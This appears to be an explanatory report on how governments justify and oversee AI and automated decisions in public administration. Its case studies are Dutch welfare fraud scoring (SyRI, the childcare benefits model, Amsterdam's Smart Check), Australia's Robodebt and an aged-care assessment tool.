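# How governments justify and oversee AI in public administration

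## What counts as AI in public administration, and how it is justified and checked

Public administration is the part of the state that applies law and policy to particular people and firms. It consists of the ministries, agencies and local authorities that collect tax, pay benefits, issue permits and send out fines. These bodies have used computers for decades. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, date the first automated mass procedures in German offices to the 1960s, in finance, social security and personnel management. Some of the software now learns from past cases instead of following a written rule, and some of it writes prose. Governments call much of this software, old and new, "artificial intelligence", although the systems have little in common technically.

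A rules-based system follows instructions that people wrote. This suits tax assessment well. German tax offices may calculate what a person owes entirely by software, using the tax return and the records they already hold, unless something in the case calls for an official. A machine-learning model instead learns its behaviour from past data. *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the example of the Canadian province of Alberta, which forecasts wildfires from historical records of fire, weather and ecology so that it can move crews and equipment in advance.

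Many models produce a risk score, a number or class that ranks a person or case for closer checking. Poland's consumer protection agency has a tool, Arbuz, that estimates how likely a clause in a standard contract is to be abusive. A case handler can then check the clause and make the final decision (Ferrari Zumbini and Conticelli, 2025, *The Law of the Algorithmic State in Central and Eastern Europe*). Authorities also score people, as when Sweden's employment service uses a tool named BÄR to predict jobseekers' chances of finding work and guide what support they get.

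A chatbot answers questions in ordinary language. Iceland's Askur, on the government's central web portal, handles 90% of citizens' correspondence, according to the OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026). An agent also takes actions. For example, an agent asked for a certificate would look up the applicant's record, fill in the form and submit it, with or without a person approving each step. When the OECD surveyed governments about 2023 and 2024, most reported simpler uses of generative AI (models that produce text or images). Officials in 20 of 36 countries used it to help them draft text and find information, and 15 countries used it to write summaries or reports.

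Automated decision-making is the use of software to make all or a substantial part of an official decision, by fixed rules or by a trained model. Some statutes define it more narrowly. Spain's Law 40/2015 covers only acts in which no civil servant has been directly involved. Ferrari Zumbini (2026) notes in *Regulatory Framework, Procedural Requirements, and Infrastructural Aspects of Automated Administrative Decisions* that such explicit definitions are rare. The narrow definition excludes most automation in practice. According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, German authorities have barely used full automation, while tools that prepare or recommend a decision have spread to many fields.

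Restricting the subject to machine learning does not make sense either. The OECD found in 2025 that government uses of AI often rely on rules-based software or long-established learning techniques. Officials also told it that older systems may have become so ordinary that nobody reports them as AI any more, which probably means that surveys undercount the software with the longest record of use.

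### Decisions that follow from facts, and decisions that need judgement

Discretion is an official's room to weigh circumstances and choose among lawful outcomes. If a camera records a car at 71 km/h where the limit is 50, and a schedule fixes the fine for that excess, there is no discretion, and any two officials should reach the same outcome. If a tenant asks the council to write off a debt because of hardship, the official has to weigh illness, children and past conduct, and could lawfully write off all, some or none of it.

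Several legal systems allow full automation only for decisions that, like speeding fines, require no judgment by officials. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, which parliament added in 2017, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and officials have neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation", meaning room to judge whether the facts meet a vague legal condition (wording from Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). Latvia permits decisions without human intervention only where no discretion is required. The Spanish region of Aragon bans automated acts wherever an official must apply subjective criteria.

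One reason is that courts need to be able to review decisions. According to an interpretation reported by Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, the German legislature wanted to confine full automation to situations that software can handle easily and a court can check completely. A judge can recompute a tax bill, but no one can recompute a judgement about hardship in the same way. Another reason is what German lawyers call fairness in the individual case. Police measures can severely restrict a person's freedom, so the law expects someone to look at that person's situation, whereas tax offices deal largely in routine measures. In Austria, the concern is more about responsibility. The Constitutional Court accepts automated decisions only under a specific law that ties each one to the competent authority.

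The line between decisions with and without discretion gives people limited protection, because it governs only the final act and German law puts few barriers in the way of tools that merely advise. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that officials using such tools may stop exercising the discretion the law gives them and accept whatever the software recommends, a tendency known as automation bias. Decisions without discretion can also be wrong, since a programmer can code the rule incorrectly or a register can hold outdated income data. Some states do not draw this line. A Dutch authority may generally decide for itself whether to use algorithms, within data protection law and the principles of good administration. In the United Kingdom, the working assumption is that public bodies may use AI unless doing so breaches a legal limit.

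### The reasons governments give

An official rationale is the reason a government states for using a system, which may differ considerably from the system's measured effect. The most familiar rationale is saving time and money. Article 14 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025 directs public administrations to use AI to work more efficiently, shorten procedures and provide more and better services. Projected savings can be large. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, estimates that AI could automate 84% of repetitive public service transactions in the United Kingdom and save the equivalent of 1,200 person-years of work a year.

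Consistency and speed are separate arguments for using AI, because a system can have one without the other. Britain's tax authority uses a tool named Outmatch to score the recorded answers of applicants for junior posts, and the OECD lists both even-handed evaluation and speed among the benefits. Brazil's tax courts group similar appeals and send them to the same officers. But a consistent system that contains a mistake repeats it for everybody.

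Governments use the phrase "detection of fraud and corruption" for two rather different activities. Some systems monitor officials and contractors. Brazil's Alice checks public purchasing for signs of fraud and error, and in 2023 it scanned nearly 191,000 acquisitions and triggered 203 audits. Lithuania is developing a tool to help corruption-prevention officers find loopholes in legal texts. Other systems monitor taxpayers and benefit claimants, who have far less power to object than a ministry or a large supplier does.

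Some governments promise to provide services before people apply for them. To do this, their registers must share data, so that a birth, for instance, can trigger a payment. ELFE, a German pilot in Bremen, is an intermediate stage. It links the birth certificate with child and parental benefits so that parents don't have to supply the same details several times, but they still have to apply.

The last rationale is national modernisation, or technological independence. The American AI Action Plan of 2025 is built around faster innovation, national infrastructure and global leadership. Spain funds ALIA, a family of public language models in Spanish and the country's other official languages, for its own administrations and other users. The OECD warns that a government that waits will end up using technology shaped by others. This rationale is the hardest to test, because a state can claim to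 have modernised without any particular service getting better.

The OECD's 2025 study of 200 AI uses in 11 functions of government found that 57% aimed to automate, streamline or tailor services and processes, 45% to improve decisions, interpretation or forecasting, and 30% to strengthen accountability or detect anomalies. Only 4% gave people outside government a tool for their own purposes. The shares overlap because one system can have several aims. Within the 57%, speeding up analytical work accounted for 31% of all uses and automating mundane tasks for just 9%, less than the usual talk of freeing officials from paperwork would suggest. The OECD cautions that its sample does not represent all government AI. The percentages also describe aims rather than results, and only 10 of 36 countries reported measuring the impact of any AI use.

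According to the OECD's 2026 count, 35 of 36 member countries use AI in at least one area of government. Of these, 31 use it in internal processes and 27 in public services, but only 13 use it in policymaking and 12 in oversight. Far fewer governments keep a central inventory of their AI uses. Three countries (Australia, Canada and Estonia) require agencies to contribute to one, and ten others make contributing voluntary.

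The count of three is now too low. Germany and the United States did not take part in the survey, and a US memorandum of April 2025 requires federal agencies to update an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. Japan has since told each ministry to compile a list and report it to the national Digital Agency.

### Six means of control

Through legal authorisation, parliament checks the administration before any system runs. Lawmakers decide whether software may take a kind of decision and on what conditions. Most of the eleven legal systems that Ferrari Zumbini compares have no general statute of this sort, so authority comes from sector laws, ordinary powers or, in the United States, presidential orders and budget-office memoranda.

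An impact assessment is a structured review of a system's possible effects on people, usually made before launch. The agency mostly assesses itself, using questions set by a central ministry. According to the OECD, 14 of 36 countries require a risk assessment in advance. Canada also publishes the results, so outsiders can dispute an agency's view of its own project. An assessment made before launch cannot catch problems that arise later, when the data or the population changes.

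Disclosure lets the public, journalists and researchers check an agency. Some disclosure is general, such as an algorithm register, in which public bodies describe the AI or algorithms they use. The Dutch register has more than 1,300 entries and the British one 131, though a voluntary register may leave out a great deal. Other disclosure concerns individual decisions. A French authority that bases a decision about someone on an algorithm must explain on request how the algorithm contributed, and France's highest administrative court has ruled that trade secrecy is not a valid reason to refuse.

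Human oversight means that a person has both the power and the practical ability to understand, correct or stop a system's output. An official with two minutes per case and no view of the inputs has the formal power but not the practical ability. Italy's 2025 law keeps the official solely responsible for any measure in which AI played a part. Austria's requirement is more concrete. The person affected must be able to intervene before or during an automated procedure, and a human assessment can then replace the computed result.

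In audit and supervision, another public body, such as an audit office or a data protection authority, checks the agency once the system is in use. Eleven of the 36 countries audit AI systems after deployment. Thirty have a regulator or an ethics body for AI. The most common activity of these bodies, in 27 of the 30, is writing procedural guidance. Far fewer audit or enforce, and a supervisor that can only advise depends on the agency's willingness to follow its advice.

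In an appeal to the courts, the person affected by a decision asks a judge to check the agency. This is the strongest part of contestability, the practical ability to learn of a decision, challenge it and have it changed. It depends heavily on disclosure, because people cannot challenge a calculation they do not know about. Ferrari Zumbini and Conticelli report that some people in Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have challenged automated decisions, often on data protection or transparency grounds. In matters such as traffic fines and tax compliance, the challengers argued that the authorities had not explained the result well enough. Hungary, Serbia and Turkey have seen no significant litigation, perhaps because people are satisfied, the systems are new, or those affected do not know that software was involved.

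### Administrative traditions

The same six means work differently across countries, partly because of administrative tradition, meaning inherited ideas and habits about what officials are for, whom they answer to and how tightly the law binds them. Article 12 of Bremen's 1947 constitution declares that "Man outranks technology and machines", and German authorities have moved slowly, under close statutory limits. British public bodies act on broad general powers and expect judges to correct them afterwards. Estonia chose early on to write digital procedures into the law of each sector rather than legislate about technology as such.

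Tradition seems to affect who can object to automation more directly than it affects how much a state automates. Infantino's *Automating Administrative Decisions in Europe and the United States* (2025) found no apparent correlation between regulatory choices and rates of adoption.

In many states a body outside the chain of command, such as a court or an independent auditor, can overrule an agency. In others, agencies answer mainly to their superiors, under a president or a ruling party. China is the clearest case of this control from above. Its data protection law extends to state bodies and gives people rights against automated decisions, but Ferrari Zumbini reports that no citizen has yet sued the government over such a decision. When officials in Henan province misused Covid health codes in 2022 to keep protesters from travelling, the remedy was internal discipline for some mid-level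 officials.

A powerful president alone does not put a country in that group. American presidents also set the rules on federal AI by order, and in 2025 the Trump administration revoked its predecessor's framework, including the duty to notify the people affected. But an American court can still strike down an agency's decision as arbitrary, regardless of who wrote the rules on AI.

Of the fifteen post-Soviet states, only Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania belong to the European Union. Its data protection regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and applies to their authorities as it does to French ones, but their national laws still differ. Latvia amended its general procedure law, and its authorities must tell people when a system made a decision and give them access to an explanation. Lithuania has changed its code of administrative offences several times since 2018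 to accommodate automated orders. Russia and Kazakhstan are outside the Union and the jurisdiction of its courts, and their presidents set the direction of AI policy.

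## The Netherlands: welfare fraud scoring, the childcare benefits scandal and the algorithm register

Several Dutch public bodies have used algorithms to look for fraud among benefit claimants. The system that ended up in court, SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, "system risk indication"), linked government databases and flagged people whose combined records looked suspicious. Parliament gave it a legal basis from January 2014, but The Hague District Court's judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), traces the practice to 2003, when benefit agencies, municipalities, the tax authority and others agreed to run joint anti-fraud teams. In 2005 a project named Waterproof compared the water consumption of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities with their declared living arrangements. After the data protection authority criticised it, investigators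 moved their record-linking into an environment that became known as the "black box".

### How SyRI picked people out

To use SyRI, at least two public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, had to form an alliance and apply to the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, fines, tax, property, housing, pensions, debts, benefits and whether someone had to follow a civic integration programme. A foundation that exchanges data for municipalities combined the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes.

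Software then checked the coded records against a risk model, a set of indicators with points attached. Less likely indicators earned more points, and a total that reached a preset threshold counted as a potential hit. The government gave parliament a few examples of possible indicators, such as two benefit recipients who register at different addresses but live together, or a bank balance that grows exponentially within a year.

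The foundation decoded the hits and sent them to the ministry's inspectorate, where analysts decided which ones deserved investigation. The minister issued risk reports for those hits, and the reports stayed in a register for up to two years. A report could not be the sole ground for a sanction. No rule required anyone to tell the person about the report, so people had to ask to find out.

### The State's case and the court's answer

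Privacy and human rights groups sued the State, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. The State replied that social security depends on public money and solidarity, and that fraud damages both. It estimated social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and the claimants did not dispute the sums. It argued that SyRI only compared facts the government already held, using a simple decision tree. The State kept the model and the indicators secret so that people could not adjust their behaviour to them.

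The judges accepted much of this. They agreed that the state should use new technology against fraud and that there was a pressing social need to do so. The claimants had argued that the SyRI projects had produced nothing. The court held that the state did not have to prove effectiveness beforehand, so the case did not settle whether SyRI caught any fraud.

The State lost on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and permits an intrusion only if it is necessary and proportionate. The legislation contained no information about which facts indicated a higher risk or how the model worked. The State gave examples but did not explain what verifiable evidence supported them. The judges could not confirm that the software was a simple decision tree. They accepted the ministers' statement that it involved no deep learning (machine learning whose workings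 are hard to trace), but added that the law would have allowed it.

People can hardly contest a risk report if they do not know the indicators. Nobody could rule out discrimination either. The State confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the software would make biased links with poverty or a migration background. The court did not find that this had happened, but it found that the legislation gave no way of checking. The State pointed out that analysts removed false positives by hand, but this did not persuade the court because the way analysts made the final selection was also secret.

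The court also objected to how the state reviewed its own projects. Each participating body assessed only whether its own files were necessary, and no independent party considered the combined data in advance. The steering group that advised the minister consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraud. The state had done one privacy assessment, for the law as a whole, and none for the five projects that followed.

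The judgment of 5 February 2020 stripped the SyRI provisions of binding effect but did not outlaw scoring claimants. The court said that risk profiles are not unlawful in themselves and left the general power to share data in place. It also declined to decide whether a risk report counted as an automated decision under EU data protection law. The court might have accepted a system with open indicators and an independent review beforehand.

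### The childcare benefits model

Nobody outside the state saw how SyRI worked internally, but investigators obtained the scorecards of another model, which the tax authority's benefits department used from 2013 to check claims for childcare benefit. About 583,000 households receive this benefit. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its findings in 2020 in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*.

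The department paid childcare benefit as an advance within eight weeks, before it could check the claim, and reclaimed the money later if the claim was wrong. The department's director said the model was meant to catch mistakes at the advance stage and so spare parents large repayments. From 2011, political pressure led the department to take a harsher approach and focus increasingly on fraud, especially after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and kept the benefits it claimed in their names.

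The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect claims. Training produced a scorecard that assigned points for several dozen indicators, including the distance between home and childcare centre. Each month the software applied the scorecard to new and changed claims and gave each a risk score between 0 and 1. A claim needed to score on several indicators to rank high. According to an employee, staff then manually checked the 100 highest-scoring claims. The department told the National Ombudsman that in principle staff checked every claim above 0.8 and added the next highest-scoring claims.

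When a claim was flagged, a staff member reviewed it instead of the system deciding automatically. Payment of the new amount could be delayed during the review, and the parent usually received a request for documents. If the documents were in order, the department paid, including the arrears. The staff member could not see which indicators had produced the score, so did not know what to look for or what to ask the parent to explain.

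One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. The director told investigators that not being Dutch raised the risk score but could never produce a high one by itself. People with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch, so dual nationality played no part in the model, although the department recorded it. The tax authority said the indicator dated from 2013, but the regulator could confirm it only from March 2016 because the department had not documented earlier training rounds.

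The regulator found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. A foreigner's right to the benefit depends on lawful residence, yet the model had no indicator for residence status. The department could have achieved its aim with less intrusive data, and it had no objective justification for treating the two groups differently. It dropped the nationality indicator in October 2018 because retraining had shown that it no longer helped to predict errors.

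### What the model did, and what the law and officials did

Nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, were wrongly accused of fraud over six years, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Families fell into debt, some into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021. The regulator's findings suggest that an algorithm was only part of the cause, although that article, like many short accounts, presents the scandal as the result of one.

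The model led to delayed payments and demands for documents, and people without Dutch nationality faced more of both. It did not decide that anyone was a fraudster. It is also unlikely to have been the main cause of the scandal, since most of the families probably came to the department's attention in some other way. One employee described staff checking 100 claims a month. At that rate, they would have checked about 7,200 claims in six years, roughly a fifth of the number of parents. This is only a rough estimate because it relies on one employee's account and assumes the practice did not change.

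In 2013 the tax authority set up a team named CAF (Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators) to find organised fraud. It mostly investigated childcare organisations. Officials, not the model, chose whom to examine, and they also used nationality. In July 2013 the department ordered a monthly count of claims by nationality to spot sudden increases. It is impossible to establish whether the counts ran every month, because the employee involved had deleted the files, citing data protection rules. In two fraud cases, known as Arena and Beilen, the department requested a list of all applicants of a particular nationality.

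Families fell into debt because the department paid benefits first and checked claims later. A family could spend the money on childcare long before an official rejected the claim, and then have to repay sums that sometimes ran to thousands of euros. The longer the delay, the larger the debt could grow. The department could choose how hard to press for repayment. In 2017 the National Ombudsman judged its approach disproportionately harsh, and an advisory committee on the benefits system later concluded that the department had deliberately sought out the limits of enforcement and crossed them. Removing the nationality indicator would not have prevented the debts or the harsh enforcement.

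### Fines and supervision

The regulator received a tip-off in April 2017. That July, the tax authority told the regulator in writing that the authority held no data on the dual nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019, the director of the benefits department conceded that this had been wrong or incomplete. If the regulator had relied on correspondence, it would have closed the case.

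In November 2021 the regulator fined the Minister of Finance a total of €2.75 million. One ground listed in the decision, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), was that the department had kept data on Dutch people's second nationality until June 2020 without a lawful basis. A letter to parliament the next month, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), noted that the state secretary had earlier endorsed the regulator's conclusions.

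A larger fine concerned FSV, an internal register in which tax officials recorded suspicions of fraud. It covered at least 244,273 people and 30,000 businesses, and staff consulted it when they built risk models, so an official's hunch could affect a score. Holla's *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023), a law firm's timeline of privacy fines, lists a €3.7 million fine in April 2022 for years of processing without a legal basis, inaccurate data and poor security.

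Oversight of the tax authority continued after the fines. Since 2024 the regulator has both monitored and guided it under a special supervision arrangement, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Beleidsreactie op brief “Verzoek tot het maken van een plan”* (2025). The regulator urgently asked for a plan to test the tools that select people for checks, including whether they comply with the EU restriction on solely automated decisions. The plan arrived on 1 December 2025, the last day allowed and more than five years after the nationality report. The regulator sent its assessment, *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026), on 23 February 2026.

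### Smart Check: Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam knew this history when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. The city wanted a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, a job caseworkers did by judgement. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, and an investigation can mean requests for bank records or an unannounced home visit. The city expected the model to flag fewer people and find more errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer residents facing debt collection.

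The news organisations Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and *Trouw* obtained the model and its test data from the city and checked the results themselves. The Pulitzer Center's account of their work is therefore better evidence than most reporting on government algorithms.

The city used an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so that staff can see what drove a score. It had 15 inputs, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided stand-ins such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. From dozens of definitions of fairness, they chose the one under which people from different groups should face wrongful investigation at similar rates.

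The Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed the scoring experiment from the start. Its objections led the city to use fewer inputs and drop age, but in March 2022 the Council called for the experiment to end. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

In the first bias test, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Leaving nationality and gender out of its inputs had not prevented this. The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few governments do. They showed the opposite biases, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

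To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data, giving less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality whose files contained serious errors and more weight to their Western counterparts. Afterwards, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and internal tests showed a 20% gain in accuracy. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, was unconvinced. He wrote that balancing the data on one characteristic does not protect people who combine several, such as women with a migration background.

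In the 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model while caseworkers reviewed the same files. Smart Check flagged more people than the caseworkers did, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, against Dutch nationals and women. The journalists also found that the model wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, which the city had not tested for. One possible explanation is that the model was trained only on people whom officials had already chosen to investigate, but was then used on everyone who applied.

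In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot. The project manager had wanted perhaps another twelve months of testing, but the team could not say with confidence that the model did not discriminate. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to flagging applications without the model, although the city's own test had measured bias in their flagging too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this the hardest part of the decision to accept. He has a point, because the city held the model to a standard that its existing process also failed. But the city found the model's problem after a few months and some 1,600 applications, before the system became routine.

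Amsterdam still uses algorithms in social policy. Since July 2025 it has used a tool to identify which requests for municipal tax relief qualify, and staff make the final decision (Municipality of Amsterdam, *Discharge advice tool*). An error in such a tool can delay help, but it does not put anyone under suspicion.

### The algorithm register

Smart Check is also listed in the national algorithm register. According to the OECD, agencies are not required to contribute to the register. Its stated aims are to increase trust in government and to let citizens, their advocates, journalists and supervisors check what the government does.

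An entry begins with a category ("impactful" or "other"), a status, start and end dates, a contact address and any impact assessments. Longer text then covers the system's purpose, the arguments for using it, the role of staff, risk management, the data and the technical design. For Smart Check, the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness* names the registers that supplied the data and describes how several employees would review each flag. It lists a data protection assessment and a human rights assessment, of a kind the EU's AI Act is set to require, and cites the assessment framework of the Court of Audit, the national audit office. The public can learn far more about Smart Check from this entry than the judges in The Hague could learn about SyRI.

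The entry is also misleading. It correctly marks the system as out of use since September 2023, but its text, last changed in September 2025, still includes the claims that the model judges applications better than staff and treats nearly all groups more equally. The pilot had contradicted both claims two years earlier. Other entries are incomplete. In September 2025 the Municipality of Amsterdam listed a face-comparison tool as impactful and in use but left the impact assessment field blank.

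Even a complete entry may not contain what people need to object. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied one Dutch city's register. They held workshops with eight people from the municipality, ombudsman offices and civil society, and asked them to map Avola, a rules-based tool that helps caseworkers decide whether someone qualifies for welfare. The participants identified dangers that the register alone did not reveal, including wrongful refusals, gradual loss of performance and the inability to contest a wrong decision. The study is too small to show how common these problems are, but the missing information on contesting a decision matters most to an applicant.

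Rotterdam's Court of Auditors concluded in 2024 that it was unclear whom the city's register was for. Some critics now want entries written for ombudsmen, regulators and campaigners instead of ordinary citizens, because those readers can understand technical detail and act on it. The register may also help inside government. De Troya and colleagues cite earlier research finding that having to fill in an entry pushes an organisation to find out which algorithms it runs and what risks they carry.

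## Australia: Robodebt and the new rules on automated decisions

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used software to bill hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The press called the scheme Robodebt. The software, which used no machine learning, spread a person's yearly income evenly across fortnights and treated the result as evidence of overpayment. This calculation produced the debt itself, whereas a high risk score in the Dutch benefits department led to a manual check.

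### How averaging creates a debt

Australian unemployment and student payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients reported those earnings to Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits. The tax office held the total that each employer had paid the person over a financial year. Centrelink had compared the two sets of records for years, but staff usually investigated a mismatch before raising a debt. Under Robodebt, software found the mismatch and sent a letter. If the person did not supply payslips, the software averaged the yearly total across fortnights and recalculated the benefit as if the averages were real earnings.

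Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$13,000 in all, then loses the job and lives on unemployment benefit from January to June. In this simplified example, the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight, and each dollar a recipient earns above A$100 a fortnight reduces it by 60 cents. The person earns nothing while on benefit, reports this truthfully and correctly receives 13 payments of A$550.

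The tax record shows $13,000 for the year. Spread over 26 fortnights, that is $500 in each, including the 13 without work. An income of $500 reduces the benefit by 60% of $400, or $240. The software therefore treats each of the 13 payments as $240 too high and calculates a debt of $3,120, although the person owes nothing. The department could add a 10% recovery fee, bringing the total to $3,432.

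Averaging is accurate for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight. For anyone with uneven work, it moves income from fortnights with wages to fortnights without, when people mostly claim benefits, so the errors tended to go against the claimant. Casual workers, students with holiday jobs and people who had just lost or found work were the most exposed, and unemployment and student payments exist largely for them.

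### Savings and the burden of proof

The government justified the scheme by the money it expected to recover. Staff had been examining about 20,000 mismatches a year, while the automated scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week at its peak. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, later found that the government had expected to save more than $4.7 billion. It saved about $406 million and spent about $971 million running, stopping and unwinding the scheme.

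Robodebt saved staff time largely by passing the work to the people who received the letters. Normally the state must prove that someone owes it money, and Centrelink had the legal power to demand pay records from employers. Under Robodebt it instead asked recipients to find their payslips, sometimes for jobs they had held years earlier at firms that had since closed. Not replying counted against them, even if they had moved house and never seen the letter. The government then used private debt collectors and kept people's tax refunds. The Royal Commission heard from families of people who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices.

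In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which made benefits policy, advised that debts calculated by averaging income might not comply with the legislation, because entitlement depended on income in each fortnight. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 did not mention that the law would have to change. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, set aside averaged debts. The government did not appeal these decisions to a court, but it kept using the method. In 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful, and officials never had the draft finalised.

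In November 2019 the government conceded a Federal Court test case brought by Deanna Amato, a former student-payment recipient. It accepted that averaged income was not enough to show that she owed anything. Days earlier, it had announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone.

A class action followed. Justice Bernard Murphy approved its settlement in 2021, finding that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about $751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid another $112 million, including legal costs. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission had revealed how much officials knew, the government agreed to pay another $475 million.

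### What the Royal Commission wanted from automated systems

Commissioner Catherine Holmes delivered her report, with 57 recommendations, in July 2023. In those on automation, she accepted that agencies would keep using it. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, she asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework and a new or expanded agency to audit automated decisions. She also recommended that people affected have a clear path to review and that departments explain each process in plain language. iTnews' *Gov to make automated decision-making transparent* reports that she wanted departments to release business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them.

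The last of these would probably have exposed Robodebt early, because any accountant who saw the averaging rule could have worked out the example above. The proposals on review would have helped less, because tribunal members ruled against the scheme and the government continued it anyway.

The government accepted the recommendation to consider a framework, which committed it to very little. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on one from late 2024. In May 2026, a research institute at the University of Technology Sydney complained in a submission to a Senate committee that nothing public had come of the consultation (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*). In the meantime, parliament had authorised automation one statute at a time. By 2024, Australian acts contained 46 provisions that let a computer make decisions, many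 without safeguards.

Brennan and colleagues list problems elsewhere, including with software that suspends and cancels payments to jobseekers. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found in 2025 that cancellations had been unlawful because the system had not been updated after the law changed. Brennan and colleagues also cite auditors' estimates that Services Australia underpaid pensioners by $1.33 billion and overpaid them by $3.67 billion over three years. These estimates are weaker evidence, because the totals alone do not show how much of the error came from software.

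In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework to regulate automated decisions in federal agencies. The framework was one of five AI safety priorities, and its stated aim was fair, accurate and transparent decision-making, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The Royal Commission had asked for much the same thing three years earlier.

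Agencies had meanwhile told the public little about their use of automation. In January 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which regulates privacy and access to government information, published a review of the websites of 23 agencies that the law authorises to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, and none of the four clearly explained how. Nine more mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they used them. None of the 23 published a policy or guidelines. The commissioner recommended that every authorised agency state which types of automation it uses and for which decisions, and give examples.

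From 10 December 2026, organisations under the Privacy Act must disclose automated decisions in their privacy policies, as Chui, Gordon and Burrett explain in *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision-making* (2026). This will only partly help someone who receives a wrong decision, because they also need to know how the software treated their own case.

### The aged-care tool that assessors cannot overrule

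In November 2025 the federal health department made the Integrated Assessment Tool compulsory for assessing older people for home support. A trained assessor interviews the person and enters the answers. One algorithm then sets the level of funding and another sets the person's priority in the queue, according to Socialmag's *Aide à domicile*. The assessor cannot override a result they think is clinically wrong, but still helps prepare the support plan and can approve some services within the limits the software sets.

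Some people whose health had worsened asked for a new assessment and received a lower classification. A Senate inquiry heard that the department had received 834 requests for internal review, a figure Brennan and colleagues date to March 2026. They also cite a 50% rise in demand for advocacy services. Without the number of assessments, it is hard to tell whether 834 is high, and frail people who are unhappy with a result may well not ask for a review.

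The Ombudsman confirmed in April that he was investigating and published a 104-page report on 26 October. He called the department's administration of the system unreasonable. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes him as writing that the department, which drafted its own rules, had failed to understand important parts of its legal framework and perhaps still did not understand them.

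According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, the Ombudsman also found no meaningful public explanation of how the tool turns answers into a result. The trials and consultations the government cited concerned earlier versions of the tool. The department had not checked that all assessors held the clinical qualifications it required. The department published some of the calculation rules on 6 October, shortly before the Ombudsman's report appeared, but the Ombudsman thought it was still unclear whether outsiders could use them to check the tool properly.

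The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm classifies people accurately. One family complained that their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months, but a single case cannot show how often the tool is wrong. His report is strong evidence about the design of the system and the department's supervision of it, but it does not settle whether assessors working freely would have done better. He asked for an independent clinical evaluation. Ministers have promised an independent review that will report in the first half of 2027.

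The usual argument for such a lock is consistency, since two people with the same answers get the same package whichever assessor visits them. That aim is reasonable, and allowing overrides would make decisions somewhat less consistent. But a questionnaire cannot record everything an assessor sees in someone's home, and the lock stops assessors from taking the rest into account.

By July the Senate had passed a bill, sponsored by the opposition, the Greens and the independents, to make the tool support assessors' professional judgement rather than replace it. The bill then needed to pass the lower house, where the government has a majority, and the government preferred a narrower remedy. In July it announced that assessors would be able to refer results they thought wrong to the department. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) gives January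 2027 as the expected start of a review route for exceptional circumstances. The Ombudsman doubted that referral would be enough and recommended that the law let assessors correct results themselves. In late November a Senate committee was still calling for that change, as Yesil reports in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026).

### Computers and "evaluative determinations" in disability insurance

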